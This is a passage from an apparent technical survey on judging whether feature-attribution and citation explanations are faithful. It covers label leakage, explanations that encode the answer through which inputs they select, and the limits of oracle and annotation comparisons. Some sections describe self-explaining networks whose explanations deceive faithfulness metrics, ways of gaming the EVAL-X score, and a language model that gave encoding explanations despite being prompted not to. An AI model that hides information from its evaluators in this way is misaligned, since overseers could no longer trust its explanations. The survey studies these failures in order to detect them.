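In a medical record, omitting a single word could produce the effect. Jethani and colleagues imagine a discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55 percent chance of readmission, but if the selection omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80 percent.

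By Lemma 2, a method that never sees the label cannot beat the complete input on average. The label can affect such a method's selection only through the input, so the selected subset is a processed version of the input. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that processing cannot add information about the label. A subset chosen without the label may still favour the true label in a single case by luck.

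Lemma 3 is about methods that explain the model's predicted class. The model computes its prediction from the input, so Lemma 2 applies and the true label doesn't leak on average. But the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

The proof again uses two bits, where x₁ is 1 in 80 percent of cases and x₂ is 1 in 50 percent. Class A has probability 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0.5 for every other input, and two other classes share the remainder equally, so the model always predicts A. The method shows x₁ if x₁ is 1 and x₂ otherwise.

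| Input | Frequency | Probability of A, full input | Bit shown | Probability of A, from that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0.50 | x₁ = 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 40% | 1.00 | x₁ = 1 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 0.50 | x₂ = 1 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | 10% | 0.50 | x₂ = 0 | 0.90 |

The explanation overstates A for half of the inputs. It understates A for the input (1, 0), but the average still rises from 0.70 to 0.74.

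Lemma 3 matters for oracles that maximise sufficiency, even though they don't use the correct answer. In the bridge case, the model gave "1932" a probability of 0.80 with all ten passages. Hiding passage 9, which gives the right year, might raise this to 0.90. The sufficiency score would then be −0.10, better than the score of 0 for a subset that preserves the output exactly, so the oracle would select a subset that leaves out the passage that made the model less certain.

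Jethani and colleagues propose *distribution-aware* methods, which prefer subsets that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their original values. Such a method would treat the rise from 0.80 to 0.90 as an error. This target seems better when a reader wants to know how certain the model was. Jethani and colleagues accept that focusing on one fixed class is useful when the question is what would raise its probability, such as the probability that a molecule inhibits a bacterium.

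### Tests on clinical data

To see whether leakage occurs in practice, Jethani and colleagues tested common attribution methods on three tasks: detecting a heart-conduction disorder from ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images, and predicting from discharge notes whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. They gradually revealed each input, starting with the top-ranked parts, to their surrogate model, which was trained on randomly masked inputs, and measured the log-likelihood of the true label at each stage.

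On all three datasets, many of the methods scored higher with part of the input than with all of it when they explained the true label.

Besides label leakage, an excess over the complete input could also arise because the surrogate estimates probabilities better from small subsets. To measure this estimation error, Jethani and colleagues used two distribution-aware methods that don't use the label, SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL. By Lemma 2, any excess these methods show must come from estimation error. FastSHAP-KL slightly exceeded the complete input on the retinal images, and SHAP-KL did so on the discharge notes. Both excesses were smaller than those of the methods that used the label, and Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause.

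The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison may underestimate the role of estimation error. A selector that knows the label can seek out subsets on which the surrogate's errors happen to favour that label, which a label-blind selector cannot do.

A further test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, isolates the cause better. SHAP-KL and SHAP-S both estimate Shapley values using a surrogate, but SHAP-S values a subset by the probability of one class, while SHAP-KL uses all classes. With the true label, SHAP-S exceeded the complete input's score, but SHAP-KL did not.

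When the methods explained the predicted class instead, neither type was clearly better overall. Distribution-aware methods had the highest score on the ECGs and retinal images, and LIME and SHAP-S tied for the highest on the discharge notes. Only the lead on the retinal images was larger than the margin of error.

### A formal definition

The definition of label leakage comes from Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*. Write x_R for the values of the selected units. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it could make,

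P(y | x_R) = P(y | x_R, the selector chose R).

Someone who knows the selected values should learn nothing more about the label from the fact that the selector chose them.

The two-bit oracle fails this test. When a bit is 1, the probability that y = 1 is normally 0.70, but it rises to 0.95 if the oracle chose that bit (flipping a coin when both bits match). Retraining makes the leak worse, because a new predictor trained on the oracle's selections would learn this higher probability, improving the log-likelihood from −0.399 to −0.199.

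Oosterhuis and colleagues define *feature leakage* in the same way, for information about the values of the hidden units. In their example, y is the sum of two independent bits, so predicting it perfectly should require both. A selector that never sees y follows this rule:

| Input | What the selector shows | y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | first bit = 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | second bit = 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | second bit = 0 | 1 |
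| (0, 0) | nothing | 0 |

Each display occurs for only one input, so a predictor that knows the selector's rule can recover both bits. It therefore always predicts the correct label, even though the selector shows only three of the eight bits in the table.

One kind of leakage can also occur without the other. In the earlier example, the oracle's choice reveals a lot about the label but nothing about the hidden bit, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

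Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values. Their method, SUWR, satisfies this condition by revealing features in steps. It bases each decision only on the values revealed so far and never hides a feature it has revealed.

This condition is very strict for explaining a finished model. LIME and Shapley values use the complete input, so whether passage 5 ranks in the top three can depend on the content of passage 9. Such a selection can still be faithful, but the leakage becomes a problem when an evaluator credits the selected passages with predictive power that comes partly from how the method chose them.

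### When the position of the selected units gives away the class

Lemma 2 limits how much a label-blind selector can achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that the result comes from the selected values. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with L2X, a method that trains two networks together, one to select pixels and the other to predict the class from them. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0 percent accuracy from a single pixel.

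The position of a selected pixel can reveal the label even when the pixel's value carries very little information about the digit. The selecting network sees the whole image, so it can recognise a 7 and then choose a pixel that the predicting network has learned to associate with 7. Ten positions are enough to encode the ten digits, and an image has 784. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove that, if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for a method that penalises each extra feature selects at most one feature.

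Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which others matter. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate in cold weather, and of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea in warm weather. Temperature matters every day, but if the system replaces an unselected temperature with 0, the predicting network can learn to treat that 0 as a sign of warm weather. The selecting network can then omit temperature on every warm day without losing accuracy.

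The same problem can arise when an evaluator retrains a model to test someone else's explanation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained model can infer the correct side from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so a remove-and-retrain test gives the good attribution a bad score.

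Rong and colleagues separate the sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the evaluator removed, and x′ the image after filling the gaps. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that mask information that the filled image does not reveal.

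In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels contain no class information and the mask contains one bit. If the hole is visible, the filled image reveals the mask completely, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit and the model can be perfectly accurate. If the filling makes the hole invisible, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The ROAD test fills the gaps left by removed inputs so that the mask is hard to detect. It also skips retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99 percent. Blurring experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that it doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape.

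If the evaluator keeps only the selected units, as in most oracle comparisons, leakage makes the selection look better than it is. If the evaluator removes those units instead, leakage makes a good explanation look bad.

### EVAL-X

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues developed EVAL-X to detect selections that encode the label. It trains a separate model to predict the label from random subsets of the input, keeping each feature with probability one half. A random mask carries no information about the label, so this model can't learn to infer the label from which features were kept. Ideally, it learns the true probability of each label given any set of visible values.

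The next table gives the results on handwritten digits. REAL-X, which the same researchers designed to avoid the problem, trains its predicting network on random subsets as well.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4 percent is close to chance. A second test was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, about half of which showed one. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 percent.

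EVAL-X detects position-based codes well, but it does not prevent a label-aware oracle from hiding unfavourable evidence. The predictor in the two-bit example is an ideal EVAL-X model, since it outputs the exact probability of each label given any visible bit, yet the oracle still reaches an accuracy of 0.95.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited a similar weakness using nothing from the model except its predicted label. For each film review, they selected the words most typical of reviews with that label. The selection therefore contains no information about how the model reached its prediction.

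They counted an EVAL-X accuracy more than 10 percent below the model's own accuracy as a sign of encoding. With ten tokens per review, it was 83.7 percent, just above the cut-off. It rose to 92.5 percent with longer selections, matching the model's own accuracy.

Hsia and colleagues also considered someone with access to EVAL-X itself. That person can search each review for a single token that makes EVAL-X output the label predicted by the model being explained, and the score will then exactly match that model's accuracy. For the case without access, they trained four imitations of EVAL-X and chose tokens by majority vote. These selections passed both accuracy-based tests once they contained 50 tokens.

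The typical words are evidence about the label, so EVAL-X correctly identifies them as predictive. Hsia and colleagues note that its creators were more concerned with justifying the label than with explaining a particular model. A high EVAL-X score can therefore show that a selection is useful, but the experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that the score measures faithfulness.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) generalise the criticism in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They call an explanation *encoding* if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs do. They prove that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR reliably ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones, and develop a score, STRIPE-X, that does. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment,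 even though their prompt had asked for non-encoding explanations.

### Selectors and self-explaining networks in 2026

Newer systems have the same problem. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies self-explaining graph neural networks, which classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, in two steps. An extractor picks out a small part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the class from that part.

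In one example, the task is to decide whether a graph contains more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor can count the colours, then output the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only needs to learn which label each of those two nodes stands for. Its predictions are then perfect, even though the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

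Azzolin and colleagues prove that five existing designs can achieve the best possible performance with explanations like these. To test this, they trained three designs to give meaningless explanations on four datasets. For example, the networks highlighted background pixels in images of digits and punctuation in film reviews. In 11 of the 12 combinations of design and dataset, the explanations closely matched the ones the researchers had chosen, and accuracy was usually similar to that of a normally trained network. The researchers also found such explanations in networks that nobody had manipulated.

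Existing faithfulness metrics often missed the deception. On the coloured graphs, a sufficiency test that replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph rejected at most 3 percent of the meaningless explanations, though it rejected 99 percent on two other datasets. A new metric, EST, combines several kinds of alteration and is more dependable than the older tests, but it still misses many cases. It rejected 94 to 100 percent on those two datasets, but only about half on the coloured graphs and 49 to 62 percent on the film reviews.

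Ellinson and colleagues try to prevent the leak during training. Their method replaces unselected values with random draws, so the predicting network has no fixed value to use as a signal. If the replacements followed the exact distribution of the hidden values given the visible ones, the network couldn't distinguish them from real data, and this kind of leakage would be impossible.

That distribution is hard to model, so in practice Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature separately. A network could in principle learn to spot unnatural combinations, such as a winter temperature on a day of high iced-tea sales. The researchers found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features, but they describe exploiting these replacements as much harder, not impossible.

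Replacing hidden inputs with random values would not stop a label-aware oracle from leaking the label. In the two-bit example, the predictor already averages over every possible value of the hidden bit, and the oracle still gains by choosing which bit to hide.

### When a subset really is better

A subset can also beat the complete input for a legitimate reason, which is that irrelevant text can make a real model's predictions worse. Passage 5 misleads the model in the bridge case, and Carton and colleagues' model did better on one dataset with the human-marked sentences than with the full text. Neither case contradicts Lemma 2, because the lemma assumes the true probability of each label given the input, which an irrelevant passage wouldn't change.

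The lemma still helps to separate the two explanations. On average, a model given a label-blind selection can't do better than an ideal reader of the complete input. If the model does better on the selection than on the complete input, the gain can be no larger than the model's shortfall from that ideal. A gain from a label-blind selection is therefore evidence of distraction.

The choice of inputs can reveal more about the true label than the complete input does only if the complete input leaves the answer uncertain. If the ten passages settle the date beyond doubt, an ideal reader gives the right year a probability of 1, and no selection can improve on that. Any advantage the oracle has must then come from the model's weaknesses. But if equally credible passages give different years, the oracle can leave out the ones that disagree with the recorded answer.

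When the answer is uncertain and several annotators have judged the same item, an evaluator can use one annotator's label to choose the inputs and another's to score the prediction, as with sampled answers. In the two-bit example, this lowers the oracle's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70 and its log-likelihood from −0.399 to −0.611, the same values as for a bit chosen without the label. This check is impossible in the bridge example because the bridge opened only once, so there is only one label.

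Another check is to give the oracle a wrong answer and see how well it does. On the input (1, 0), it can find a bit that raises the probability of either label to 0.7, so its success with the true label means little. If the only problem is a long, irrelevant passage, removing it may raise the probability of the right answer alone. But the check can raise false alarms. In the bridge case, the oracle could also find good support for "1932", although a careful reader would notice that passage 5 describes a different bridge.

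The most practical test is to compare the oracle with a selection rule that was developed on other questions and has no access to the answers. Suppose the model answers 62 percent of new questions correctly from all ten passages, 68 percent from the passages the rule selects, and 85 percent from the oracle's passages. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the rule's gain of 6 points shows that the full set of passages was distracting the model. The remaining 17 points could be leakage, or some of them could come from removing distractions that a better rule would also remove.

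## Inputs that help reach the right answer and inputs the model used

Even without noise or label leakage, an oracle comparison invites a mistaken inference: "This attribution misses the oracle's inputs, so it is unfaithful." An oracle built from the correct answer or from human annotation identifies inputs that support the correct answer. The model's output depended on those same inputs only if three premises are true:

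1. The model answered correctly.
2. It used the evidence that makes the answer correct.
3. No other evidence would have served.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose a model reads three passages about the bridge, A, B and C, and chooses between the right answer, "1923", and a wrong one, "1932". Let the score of "1923" be the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "1932". Without any passages, the score is 0. Passage A adds 2, passage B adds 1, and passage C subtracts 4. The total is −1, so the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.73 and answers wrongly.

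The label-aware oracle keeps A and B, which together raise the score to 3. A faithful explanation of the error includes C, because the model would have answered "1923" without it.

| Selected subset | Probability of "1932" from the subset alone | Probability of "1932" without the subset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Share of the oracle's passages found |
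|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 100% |
| C | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0% |

The explanation that shares no passages with the oracle scores much better on both faithfulness metrics. Removing the oracle's passages even raises the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

The result also depends on which answer the attribution explains. If the evaluator asks what affected the score of "1923", the exact attribution is +2, +1 and −4, and its top two passages are the same two the oracle selects. If the evaluator asks about "1932", the signs reverse and C ranks first. Both attributions are accurate, but the model answered "1932", so only the second explains its answer.

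Models make errors often enough for this distinction to matter. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models the top 20 retrieved passages for each question in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The models answered 36 to 42 percent of the questions incorrectly.

*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (Hua, Castellucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that may involve passages like C. The researchers gave two models a passage containing the answer, plus either the four passages that a search component ranked highest or four random ones. Phi-4 answered 91.4 percent of the questions correctly with the random passages and 87.0 percent with the retrieved ones. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.2 percent correctly with the random passages and 80.3 percent with the retrieved ones.

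Phi-4 was right with the random passages and wrong with the retrieved ones on 186 questions, and the reverse happened on 58. The passage that annotators marked was present both times, so naming it can't explain why the answer changed. The retrieved passages may have misled the model, as C does. The random passages may also have helped, since earlier work found that adding random passages can improve answers.

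An evaluator can make the first premise true by discarding the model's errors, but then the test no longer covers them. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) did this in *ShapBPT*. For their main test of explanations for image classifiers, they kept only images where the outlined object belonged to the class the model predicted.

### When the model takes a shortcut

A correct prediction can also rest on the wrong evidence. Suppose a hospital that treats many patients with lung lesions puts a metal tag in the corner of its X-rays, and a classifier learns to predict "lesion" from the tag. On a tagged X-ray that does show a lesion, the prediction is right, and a radiologist outlines the lesion as the evidence. Covering the lesion doesn't change the prediction, but covering the tag does.

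If a classifier relies on a tag in an X-ray, a faithful attribution highlights the tag and has no overlap with the radiologist's outline. A method that ignores the classifier and highlights anything abnormal in the X-ray overlaps perfectly. Finding shortcuts like the tag is one of the main reasons to use attributions, so scoring by overlap penalises methods that are useful for this purpose.

Rashid and colleagues recognise the problem. In one of their experiments, a network detects brown hair and glasses in photographs of faces, and they note that it probably uses other facial features too. They argue that such mismatches shouldn't bias a comparison between methods, because they test every method on the same images and the same model.

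Scoring explanations against object outlines can rank a less faithful method above a more faithful one, because mismatches between the outlines and what the model used don't lower every method's score equally. Suppose a model relies on the object in 80 images out of 100 and on the background in the other 20. A method that always finds what the model used will match the outlines in 80 images. A method that always outlines the object will match in all 100, although it is wrong about the model in 20 of them.

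The same doubt applies to their experiment with a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. Most methods highlighted large parts of the background. Rashid and colleagues regard these maps as confused, but the maps could be accurate if the transformer relied on the background. Their own method highlighted the objects and did best on metrics based on the model's output. Its results on those metrics are better evidence in its favour than its overlap with the objects.

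For language models, memory can have the same effect as the tag. The models in the Zhang study answered 59 to 76 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, without reading any passage. So even when a model is given passages, its right answer may not depend on them, as in the Berlin example.

### When other evidence would have served

Suppose the model does use its passages, and that D and E both give the right year. The model assigns "1923" a probability of 0.90 with either passage or both, and 0.10 with neither. One passage is enough, and the oracle selects D because it comes first. An attribution that names E has no overlap with the oracle subset, although E supports the answer just as well.

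Leave-one-out can't show whether the model read the year from D, E, or both. An evaluator can avoid penalising the choice of E by accepting any subset that does as well as the oracle's, but must first find all such subsets.

Annotated datasets often omit alternative evidence. Zhang and colleagues used a version of Natural Questions in which an extra round of annotation had raised the average number of Wikipedia pages marked as evidence from 1 to 1.57 per question. They still found unmarked passages that led models to the right answer. On inspection, most of these passages were genuinely useful, and annotators may never have seen them.

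Planted evidence can also be larger than necessary. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a benchmark in which the correct explanation is a "house", a triangle on top of a square, within a larger graph. For several types of node, the triangle or the square alone also led to the right prediction in nearly all cases. An explanation that names only the triangle finds three of the house's five nodes, so its recall is 60 percent. If the network needs only the triangle, the missing 40 percent is a fault in the reference explanation.

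### Evidence that is useful to one model but not another

The Zhang study, first released in October 2025, shows how much the right evidence can vary between models. A model answers each question once with no passages and once with each candidate passage alone. An answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer. A passage is "gold utilitarian" for a model if the model is wrong with no passages and right with that passage.

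Only about half of the human-annotated passages qualified on Natural Questions and a set of factual questions from the Bing search engine. Prior knowledge accounts for some of the rest, as in the Berlin example. But without passages, the models could answer only 25 to 36 percent of the Natural Questions and 17 to 21 percent of the Bing questions.

In other cases, the model failed to use a good passage. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. Human-annotated passages that didn't qualify had higher perplexity than those that did, so the models may have had trouble reading them. This is only a correlation, but prior knowledge is unlikely to explain it, since familiar facts should make a passage easier to predict.

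The next table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly with different evidence.

| Evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 retrieved passages | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Human-annotated passages | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| The model's own gold utilitarian passages | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

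The last row has an advantage because the correct answers determined which passages qualified. Testing whether one model's passages help another model is more informative. These passages helped less than the human-annotated ones, and they transferred better within the Qwen family than from Llama to Qwen.

The definition may partly explain this poor transfer. If Llama already knows an answer, no passage qualifies for Llama, so its set is empty and can't help a Qwen model that doesn't know the answer. The definition also ignores how passages interact, so it includes duplicates of a qualifying passage and excludes passages that answer a question only in combination.

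A passage can influence a model without helping it, which matters when evaluating attributions. For example, Hua and colleagues asked models who lives in the blue house in *Balamory*, a British children's television programme, with and without a badly formatted cast list that contained the answer, Edie McCredie. Phi-4 answered correctly only with the list. A much smaller Qwen model was wrong both times, but its answer changed from "Bella" to "Mr. and Mrs. Green" when it was given the list.

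The list is useless to the smaller model by Zhang's definition, yet the model's answer clearly depended on it. The new name may come from the list, which mentions a green house. A faithful attribution for this answer should include the list, even though a test of usefulness would exclude it.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked passages by how much attention each model gave them while answering, then compared the ranking with the gold utilitarian passages. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, the attention ranking scored 38.2 for Llama, while the search component's original order scored 52.3. This is good evidence that attention is a poor guide to which passages are useful, but not that it misrepresents which passages Llama used, because Llama may have attended to passages that misled it.

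### Scoring attributions against annotated sentences

Studies of context attribution often use human annotation as the standard even when they aim to find causes. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds text that caused the model to produce it. The paper's own method is a contributive version of leave-one-out that measures how much the model's probabilities change at each word of the original response. It attributes the response to the context sentence whose removal causes the largest total change.

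For example, a model reads a text about mosquitoes and answers that a mosquito has two wings. The method picks the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings", and the probability changes most at the word "two".

Li and colleagues then calculate accuracy as the share of cases in which annotators had marked the chosen sentence. Their method was about 10 percent more accurate on average than earlier ones. But this measure applies a corroborative standard to a contributive method, so a sentence that caused the answer counts as a mistake if no annotator marked it.

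The score still contains some information about faithfulness. One dataset, MuSiQue, has an average of 94 sentences per question. A method that considers only the effect of removing sentences would rarely find a marked one by chance, so if it finds them often, this suggests that the model depends on the marked sentences and that the method can detect them. This reasoning doesn't apply to methods that compare the wording of sentences and answers, because they could find the marked sentence without any information about the model.

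A miss is much harder to interpret. The attribution method may have failed, or the model may have been wrong, used a different sentence, or relied on its memory. Li and colleagues found that up to 99.3 percent of the models' answers were correct when the attribution matched the annotation. To interpret the misses, an evaluator would need the same figure for cases without a match. If many of those answers were wrong, the attribution method might not have caused the misses.

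Li and colleagues also consider cases where removing any single sentence has almost no effect. They would report that the model used no evidence from the context, since it probably answered from memory or the context was irrelevant. This is more honest than naming the sentence whose removal had the largest effect, although an overlap score would count it as a miss. But the same pattern can also occur when two sentences state the same fact. Removing both would distinguish redundancy from memory.

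### Correct citations and faithful citations

Many systems ask the model to cite the sources it used. Wallat and colleagues treat such citations as self-explanations and set three conditions for a faithful one: the cited document is in the context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same conditions. An evaluator can check the first two by reading the documents, but checking the third requires an experiment on the model.

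Some systems write the answer first and then search for a supporting document, so they can meet the third condition only by luck. Their citations may still match the annotated evidence perfectly. The reverse inference, that an attribution is faithful because it matches the oracle, is therefore no safer than the original.

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations that a model writes along with its answer, using Command R+, a large model that its developer had trained to cite sources. They planted a few words from a cited statement in another document, a method that Khan and Bhuyan later adapted. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases if that document was random, 57 percent if the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for another statement.

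The 55 percent figure needs the most caution, as the later experiment by Khan and Bhuyan shows. When they counted any citation of an already cited passage, the rate was 79 to 90 percent after planting words in it. In a control without the planted words, the rate was 100 percent, because they had chosen the passage for being cited. Wallat and colleagues looked for the citation on the same statement, which reduces the problem, but they had no such control.

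Khan and Bhuyan did find an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points for these passages when they used a stricter count based only on the original statement, but most of those estimates were imprecise. For random passages, the control rate was only 0.2 percent, so nearly all of the effect there came from the planted words.

A citation that moves to the altered document is also hard to interpret. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted words don't change how the model produces its answer. If the model started to rely on those words, citing the altered document would be causally accurate, even if the document is poor evidence.

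Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared a Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with rewards for correct final answers. All four received the same five passages for each question. The table shows how often a citation moved to the passage with the planted words.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
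|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents showed a clear improvement, and R-Search did slightly worse than the original model. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. But the result fits the distinction between inputs that help and inputs the model used, because the reward depended on the answer and not on whether the agent named the passage it used.

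Models are also unreliable when prompted to select the passages that are useful to them. In the Zhang study, even the best prompts produced selections that matched the gold utilitarian passages with F1 scores of only about 50 to 54 percent. Each model also answered better with a stronger model's selections than with its own. This suggests that the models were judging the general quality of the evidence and had little ability to identify which passages would help them in particular.

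### When overlap does test faithfulness

The inference from missing the oracle's inputs to being unfaithful is valid if experimenters know what the model uses. Rashid and colleagues created this situation by replacing the image classifier with a formula. Let G be the pixels of the outlined object and S the pixels that remain visible. The output of this ideal model is

ν(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|,

which is the share of the object that is visible. Each object pixel adds exactly 1/|G| to the output, whichever other pixels are visible, and each background pixel adds nothing. There are no shortcuts and no redundant pixels. The outline is the ground truth for this model, so an attribution that highlights the background is definitely wrong.

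Rashid and colleagues added this experiment because a real classifier might recognise an object from a few details or from something correlated with it. Their method estimates Shapley values for regions that follow the colours and outlines in an image. At every limit they tested, from 100 to 1,000 runs of the ideal model, it beat an otherwise similar method that uses rectangular regions.

This is sound evidence that the method can recover a dependence on whole objects, but it doesn't show that the method would do as well on a real network that relies on scattered patches of texture. Testing on a model that responds to complete objects also gives an advantage to a method that follows their outlines.

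The September 2026 synthetic framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keeps a trained model fixed and defines the importance of a part of the input as the fall in the model's output when the experimenter removes that part. The training data include artificial birds with missing parts, so removing a wing doesn't produce an unfamiliar input.

The reference comes from the model's behaviour, so it remains usable when the model is wrong or relies on a shortcut. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could still use their time-series classifier to test explanations, although its F1 score was only 0.63.

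Removing one part at a time still gives redundant parts too little importance. The reference also gives every pixel of a part the same importance, so a method that highlights only the edge of a wing loses points even if the model relies on that edge.

The results for tables of numbers show how much the choice of intervention matters. Each example has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the experimenter "removes" a feature by lowering it one step. Its importance is therefore

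g = f(x) − f(x with that feature lowered by 0.01),

which is approximately 0.01 times the gradient. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the gradient method scored 0.98, while the other five methods scored between 0.56 and 0.78.

The gradient method's near-perfect score is almost guaranteed, much as occlusion is optimal on metrics defined by single removals. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, but it measures something different, the effect of raising a feature from 0 to its actual value, so the lower score doesn't show that it measures that effect badly. On the bird images, where removal means taking away a whole part, all six methods scored between 0.29 and 0.38.

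### When the model ignores the planted evidence

Faber and colleagues warned in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that graph neural networks may not use the planted evidence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of the pitfalls they identified.

The ground truth can be wrong about which inputs a network used because of the network's bias terms, which are constants that it adds whatever the input. Suppose graphs of one class contain pattern A and graphs of the other contain pattern B. The network can learn to detect only B and predict the first class by default. It may reach perfect accuracy without ever using A. An explanation method that doesn't find A is then correct, even though the ground truth includes A. The detector of personal attacks that predicts "no attack" from a blank comment works in a similar way.

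Another pitfall is that a trivial method may find the planted pattern. If the pattern always surrounds the node that the network classifies, a method that names the nearest neighbours will score well without consulting the network. A poorly trained network causes the opposite problem, because it may never have learned the pattern that the explanation method is supposed to find. Faber and colleagues built three synthetic datasets to avoid these problems.

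*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) likewise calls it incorrect to judge an explanation against ground truth that the network doesn't rely on. It introduces a generator of synthetic graphs designed to avoid the same pitfalls. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes testing the trained network to find the smallest pattern that produces the right prediction with high certainty, then using that pattern as the ground truth for that network. If the triangle is enough, it replaces the house as the ground truth.

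One result suggests that these problems don't always change which method scores best. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explanation methods on three datasets with known patterns, first by how well the parts they selected overlapped with those patterns, then by whether those parts were necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two rankings were strongly correlated, which would be surprising if the networks had made little use of the patterns.

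This supports using planted patterns to compare methods on those datasets, but it doesn't make the patterns a reliable standard for individual explanations. A method with the best average on both scores can still be right to leave out the planted pattern on a particular graph if the network ignored it there.

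## How to build and read an oracle comparison

A comparison with an oracle is easiest to interpret if the evaluator decides what it should test before computing any scores. For the bridge question and others like it, the work has five steps:

1. *State the claim.* "The answer '1932' depended on passages 3, 5 and 7" is a claim about faithfulness. "Passages 3, 5 and 7 help the model answer correctly" is a claim about usefulness and needs a different metric.
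2. *State what the oracle knows.* It may use the correct answer, human annotation, the model's outputs on altered inputs, or several of these.
3. *Match the conditions.* Score the explanation and the oracle with the same metric, budget, removal rule and model.
4. *Select and score on separate draws.* If outputs or labels are noisy, an oracle scored on the draws that selected it gets credit for luck.
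5. *Report the reference points side by side.* These are a floor, a *label-blind* ceiling (one that doesn't depend on the correct answer) and the label-aware oracle.

### Stating the claim and matching the conditions

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. To test whether "1932" depended on passages 3, 5 and 7, an evaluator could remove those passages, count a fall in the probability of "1932" as favourable, and average the falls over many questions. Once the input and the explanation are fixed, the evaluator must choose the alterations without using the model's scores, or they could keep only the alterations on which the explanation did well.

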